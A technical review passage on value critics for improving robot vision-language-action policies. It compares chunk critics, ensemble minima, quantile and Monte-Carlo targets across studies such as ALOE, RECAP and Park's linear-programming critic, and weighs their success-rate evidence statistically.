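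A chunk critic estimates the value of a whole sequence of actions, whereas an ordinary multi-step target is used to estimate the value of the first action alone. In the simplified kitchen with 60 units of work, an expert completes three units per step and the planner one. A single expert action followed by the planner has a value of −1 − 57 = −58. A ten-step target from an expert episode gives −10 − 30 = −40, which is too high for that single action because it includes the benefit of nine more expert steps. For a chunk critic, −40 is correct because the robot carries out all ten actions before the planner continues.

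The drawback is that the policy almost never proposes a chunk that matches a recorded one, as Park (2026) points out in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*. The critic bootstraps less often but has to extrapolate further each time. ALOE's robots also replan after 5 or 25 actions, so the critic estimates the value of following each plan for longer than the robots actually do.

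In ALOE's phone-packing task, the robot puts a phone in a box and closes the lid. Successful completions per hour rose from 52.9 with single steps to 72.6 with chunks of 5 actions, 75.2 with 15 and 83.3 with 50. The success rate rose from 70% to 85%, with standard errors of about 5 or 6 points. These results fit the idea that longer chunks spread the reward signal faster, but the versions may also have learned from different data, because ALOE adds the current policy's new attempts to the log in every round. The experiment also does not compare bootstrapping with complete returns.

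### Pessimism and outliers

ALOE trains several critics and uses the lowest of their values when it updates the policy. The critics should disagree more where they extrapolate, so taking the minimum should lower the value more there than where data are plentiful. If the critics' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 steps, the lower of two values is on average 2.8 steps too low, and the lowest of four is 5.1 steps too low. The critics in ALOE are separate outputs of one network, so their errors are probably similar, and the minimum probably gives less protection against overestimation than it would with independent errors.

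Yang and colleagues tested the ensemble by having the robot sort objects not used in training. The robot succeeded 45% of the time with the mean of two critics, 60% with a single critic, 70% with the lower of two and 75% with the lowest of four. Each figure has a standard error of about 6 points. The 25-point gain from using the lower of two critics instead of their mean is probably real, but the differences between versions with adjacent success rates could be due to chance.

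Choosing the action with the highest estimated value makes overestimation worse. If 16 grasps are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 5 steps, the best-looking grasp appears on average 8.8 steps better than it is. Park therefore discards unusually high values before choosing. For 16 proposed chunks, the cut-off is the upper quartile plus half the distance between the quartiles. With one robot policy, this raised success from 51.9% to 59.2%, compared with 49.7% without a critic. The chunk with the highest value survived the cut in only 19% of decisions. In a test that combined proposals from two policies, success was 75.8% with 16 proposals and 67.2% with 64, as one would expect if having more proposals makes it easier to pick an overestimated one.

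### Quantiles of recorded action values

Another safeguard is to bootstrap only from recorded actions, but to favour the better ones. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict, for each state, the distribution of the critic's values over the recorded actions. The target uses a quantile of this distribution. The π∗0.6 critic also predicts a distribution, but of returns, and uses its mean.

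In the plate log, a quarter of the recorded lifts at s′ have an action value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. Their mean is 0.25, their 0.6 quantile is 0 and their 0.9 quantile is 1. None of these equals the retrained planner's value of 0.7. A high quantile estimates what a policy could achieve by choosing well among the recorded actions. This is useful for improving a policy, but it can overstate the value of a policy that cannot copy the experts.

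Wang and colleagues lower the quantile where the predicted distribution is spread out:

τ = τ_base − 0.3 × normalised entropy,

within fixed limits. The entropy is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when it considers all values equally likely. They set τ_base to 0.6 for training on old data and 0.9 once robots were collecting new data. On four long tasks such as making tea, the average score with quantiles was 0.79 before the robots collected new data and 0.91 afterwards. An *expectile*, a kind of average that gives high values more weight, scored 0.72 and 0.78. Both versions bootstrap from recorded actions, so the comparison isolates how the critic summarises their values. It says little about whether the target should come from the current policy.

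### Monte-Carlo returns in π∗0.6

A pooled Monte-Carlo critic can do worse than a current-policy critic because its targets are noisier and because they average to the value of a mixture of policies rather than the current one. An experiment can separate these causes by changing only the noise in the targets or only the policy whose value they average to. Replacing complete returns with current-policy bootstrapping changes both, and adds the critic's own errors to the targets.

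The results of RECAP, Amin and colleagues' method, show that a critic fitted to pooled complete returns can support large improvements. After a policy had learned from demonstrations, adding data from the robot more than doubled successful completions per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

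Mixing in more data sometimes took more than one round to help. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts, without corrections, raised throughput by 50%. For box assembly, each round added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level after the second. In a stricter laundry test, two rounds of 600 attempts produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time.

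RECAP calculates an advantage by adding the rewards over N steps to the change in the critic's value. This spreads the source offset over the episode rather than removing it. In the simplified kitchen, with equal shares of expert and planner visits, the pooled value with u units of work left is −2u/3. Over three steps, an expert completes nine units and gets an advantage of −3 + 6 = +3, while the planner completes three units and gets −3 + 2 = −1. Any cut-off between these would label all ordinary expert work as good and all ordinary planner work as bad. RECAP labels every human correction as good regardless of its advantage, assuming that experts correct well.

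The π∗0.6 experiments do not isolate the effect of variance or mismatch, because Amin and colleagues did not try a different critic. They compared RECAP with two other ways of training the policy on the same data, and the policy trained with RECAP folded laundry much faster than the other two.

### A value function that memorised its episodes

RECAP did not help in a study of robotic chess. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated arm to move a king between two named squares. They combined 1,000 demonstrations with 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeded 32% of the time, and trained a value function on the returns.

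A value function with 3 billion parameters, trained for two passes over the data, memorised its training episodes and was no better than chance on new ones. When a value function has memorised an episode, its predictions rise by exactly one step for every step the robot takes, so all the advantages are zero and the labels carry no information. A network with 500 million parameters, trained for a single pass, ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time four seconds into unseen episodes, before the grasp. Its average error was still about 14 seconds on unseen episodes, compared with 9 on training episodes.

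The better value function did not produce a better policy. The table shows success rates over 1,000 trials, with a margin of error of about 3 points for each rate.

| Training data and labels | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9 |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts | 32.9 |
| RECAP labels | 30.0 |
| RECAP labels from a value function that had not seen the episode | 31.3 |
| Every step labelled by the episode's final outcome | 29.8 |

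Memorisation is a risk when each episode provides only one noisy return for hundreds of similar images, so the failure is related to variance. But Kripner and Straka changed the network's size and training time together and kept the same kind of target, so their study does not isolate the effect of variance. It also does not test the mismatch, because every critic learned from the same mixture. The versions in the table also lacked the original RECAP's human corrections and its earlier training with advantage labels. Adding corrections from an automatic coach raised success to 34.7% on these trials but lowered it from 50% to 46% on an easier set.

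Robots can also improve a lot without any value estimate. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that share their successful attempts. When a robot fails, the system looks for successful episodes that passed through similar situations and trains the shared policy to imitate those parts more often. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. A large gain in a robot's success rate is therefore weak evidence that its critic was accurate.

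### Replacing parts of ALOE's critic

Yang and colleagues come closer to testing the critic itself, because they replaced parts of it while keeping the rest of the training method. On laundry folding, the success rate was 58.7% with the full critic, 50.3% with a TD critic that did not take actions as input, and 45.0% with a critic that also lacked action inputs but used complete returns instead of TD.

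These changes do not correspond exactly to the two explanations. A critic that does not take actions as input learns state values from the recorded transitions, without using an action from the current policy, so its values already describe the mixture. Removing the actions therefore changes which policy the critic evaluates, and also prevents it from distinguishing good actions from bad ones in the same state. Also switching to complete returns mainly affects the noise and the bootstrapping errors, although the two methods can converge to different values, as they did in the plate example.

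Each laundry figure has a standard error of about 6.4 points. The differences of 8.4 and 5.3 points between successive versions each have a standard error of about 9, so either could easily be due to chance. Even the total difference of 13.7 points is only 1.5 standard errors.

Results on the other tasks strengthen the evidence that hiding the actions has an effect. The table's last column shows a separate comparison method, advantage-weighted regression with a Monte-Carlo critic, which trains the policy the same way as ALOE.

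| Task | Full ALOE (%) | TD without actions (%) | Monte-Carlo critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 80.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Laundry folding | 58.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Product sorting | 87.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Phone assembly | 95.0 | – | 80.0 |

Over the first three tasks, full ALOE averaged 75.2%, the TD critic without actions 65.1%, and the Monte-Carlo critic 65.7%. The 10-point difference between full ALOE and the TD critic without actions is about 2.2 standard errors. Since the TD critic without actions and the Monte-Carlo critic scored nearly the same, ALOE's advantage seems to come from evaluating actions under the current policy, not from the lower variance of TD targets. On laundry, two versions with Monte-Carlo critics scored 45.0% and 52.2%, a larger gap than between TD and Monte-Carlo.

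The standard errors cover only the 60 trials of each finished policy and leave out differences between training runs. Another weakness of the comparison with advantage-weighted regression is that each method collected its own data. On phone packing, ALOE's success rates in the last three rounds were 45%, 65% and 80%, compared with 10%, 40% and 65% for the Monte-Carlo version. A policy that improves early records more successes to learn from, so a small difference between critics can grow.

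The mixture in these experiments changed quickly. During phone assembly, the share of frames under human control fell from 81.2% to 6.0%, so a critic fitted to pooled returns would have been estimating an average that kept changing.

Yang and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with the returns of the current policy. The correlation was 0.96 for ALOE's predictions and 0.76 for the Monte-Carlo critic's. The rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.93 and 0.91. These results are more direct evidence on the mismatch than success rates are, but a correlation ignores any constant error, so adding 20 steps to every prediction would not change it.

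### Bootstrapping from recorded actions on real robots

Another group, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found the opposite ranking in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training*. The critic in their method, RAPolicy, bootstraps only from recorded chunks and uses an expectile to favour the better ones. They compared RAPolicy with their own version of ALOE on four tasks, with one or two hours of robot time and 20 trials per task.

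| Task | RAPolicy (%) | ALOE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a charger | 100 | 30 |
| Putting a banana in a basket | 95 | 55 |
| Stacking blocks | 70 | 5 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 80 | 50 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but their cause is unclear. RAPolicy calculates its targets without running the large robot policy, so it can make more updates in the same time. It also generates actions in a single step, and takes half of each training batch from a store of human interventions and its fastest successes. The paper describes the feedback of errors from poorly covered actions only as a possible problem. The result shows that evaluating the current policy is not always the best choice when time is short, but it does not isolate the effects of variance or mismatch.

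Wang and colleagues give a reason why mixed control might also harm critics that bootstrap from recorded data. When they trained on old data for their long tasks, each target covered ten chunks of 30 actions, or about 10 seconds. Once 16 robots were collecting new data and people sometimes took over, long targets became less effective, so they switched to a single chunk. They suggest that long targets are more likely to cross from robot to human control, so that the rewards no longer come from one policy. In the kitchen example, nine expert steps raised the apparent value of one action from −58 to −40 in this way. However, Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation separately and give no figures for long and short targets. By that stage the critic had also already learned from old data, so it had less need of long targets.

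Their full method averaged 0.95 over eight tasks, compared with 0.85 for their version of RECAP. On the four long tasks, the scores were 0.91 and 0.77. The comparison changes much more than the critic:

- **Old data:** their method learned from 652 hours of recordings, including 188 hours in which people deliberately explored failures. RECAP used the 337 hours of demonstrations.
- **New data:** RECAP had two rounds of autonomous attempts, each of about 60 robot-hours. Their method had about 60 robot-hours in total, but these included human interventions, and the policy was able to improve continuously during collection.
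- **Policy training:** RECAP labels actions as good or bad, while their method uses the critic's gradient to show in which direction an action should change.

Before it collected any new data, their method scored 0.79 on the long tasks, only slightly above RECAP's 0.77. RECAP was better at making tea and fruit juice, and worse at mixing cocktails and packing shoes. Most of the final difference therefore appeared during the online stage. The data, the length of the targets and the frequency of updates all changed in that stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either variance or mismatch.

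### Changing which policies supply the data

Park directly varied the mix of policies that supplied the training data. In simulated kitchens, two fixed robot policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, proposed chunks and a critic chose among them. The critics learned from 300 attempts per task by π0.5, 300 by GR00T, or 150 by each. Park tested a TD critic and a new one based on linear programming. The new critic minimizes its value estimates subject to two conditions. Each recorded chunk's value must be at least its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and each state's value must be at least that of any chunk recorded there.

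The table gives success rates over 360 scenes. Without a critic, π0.5 succeeded in 49.7% of them and GR00T in 71.1%.

| Policy proposing chunks | Critic | π0.5 data | GR00T data | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | TD | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.8 |
| π0.5 | Linear program | 59.2 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| GR00T | TD | 73.6 | 75.0 | 71.4 |
| GR00T | Linear program | 73.9 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| Both | TD | 68.1 | 71.1 | 74.2 |
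| Both | Linear program | 75.8 | 65.0 | 73.9 |

Compared with using π0.5 data alone, mixing the data helped in three of the six rows and hurt in the other three. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points and comes from a single training run, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. The clearest result is that critics trained only on GR00T's attempts made π0.5 worse than it was without a critic. Park's explanation is that GR00T's attempts do not include the kinds of chunks that π0.5 proposes, whereas the attempts of π0.5, the weaker and more varied policy, do include the kinds that GR00T proposes.

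The study does not isolate the effect of variance or of mismatch. Both critics favour the best recorded actions instead of estimating the value of one policy, and neither learns from complete returns alone. The half-and-half log also contains half as many attempts by each policy, so changing the mixture also changes how much data the critic gets from each.

However, the linear program is closer to Monte-Carlo estimation than it appears. If no camera image ever repeats, each recorded state has only one recorded chunk, and that state's value in the exact solution is the discounted return of its episode. The estimates can then combine π0.5's experience with GR00T's only if the network generalizes across similar images.
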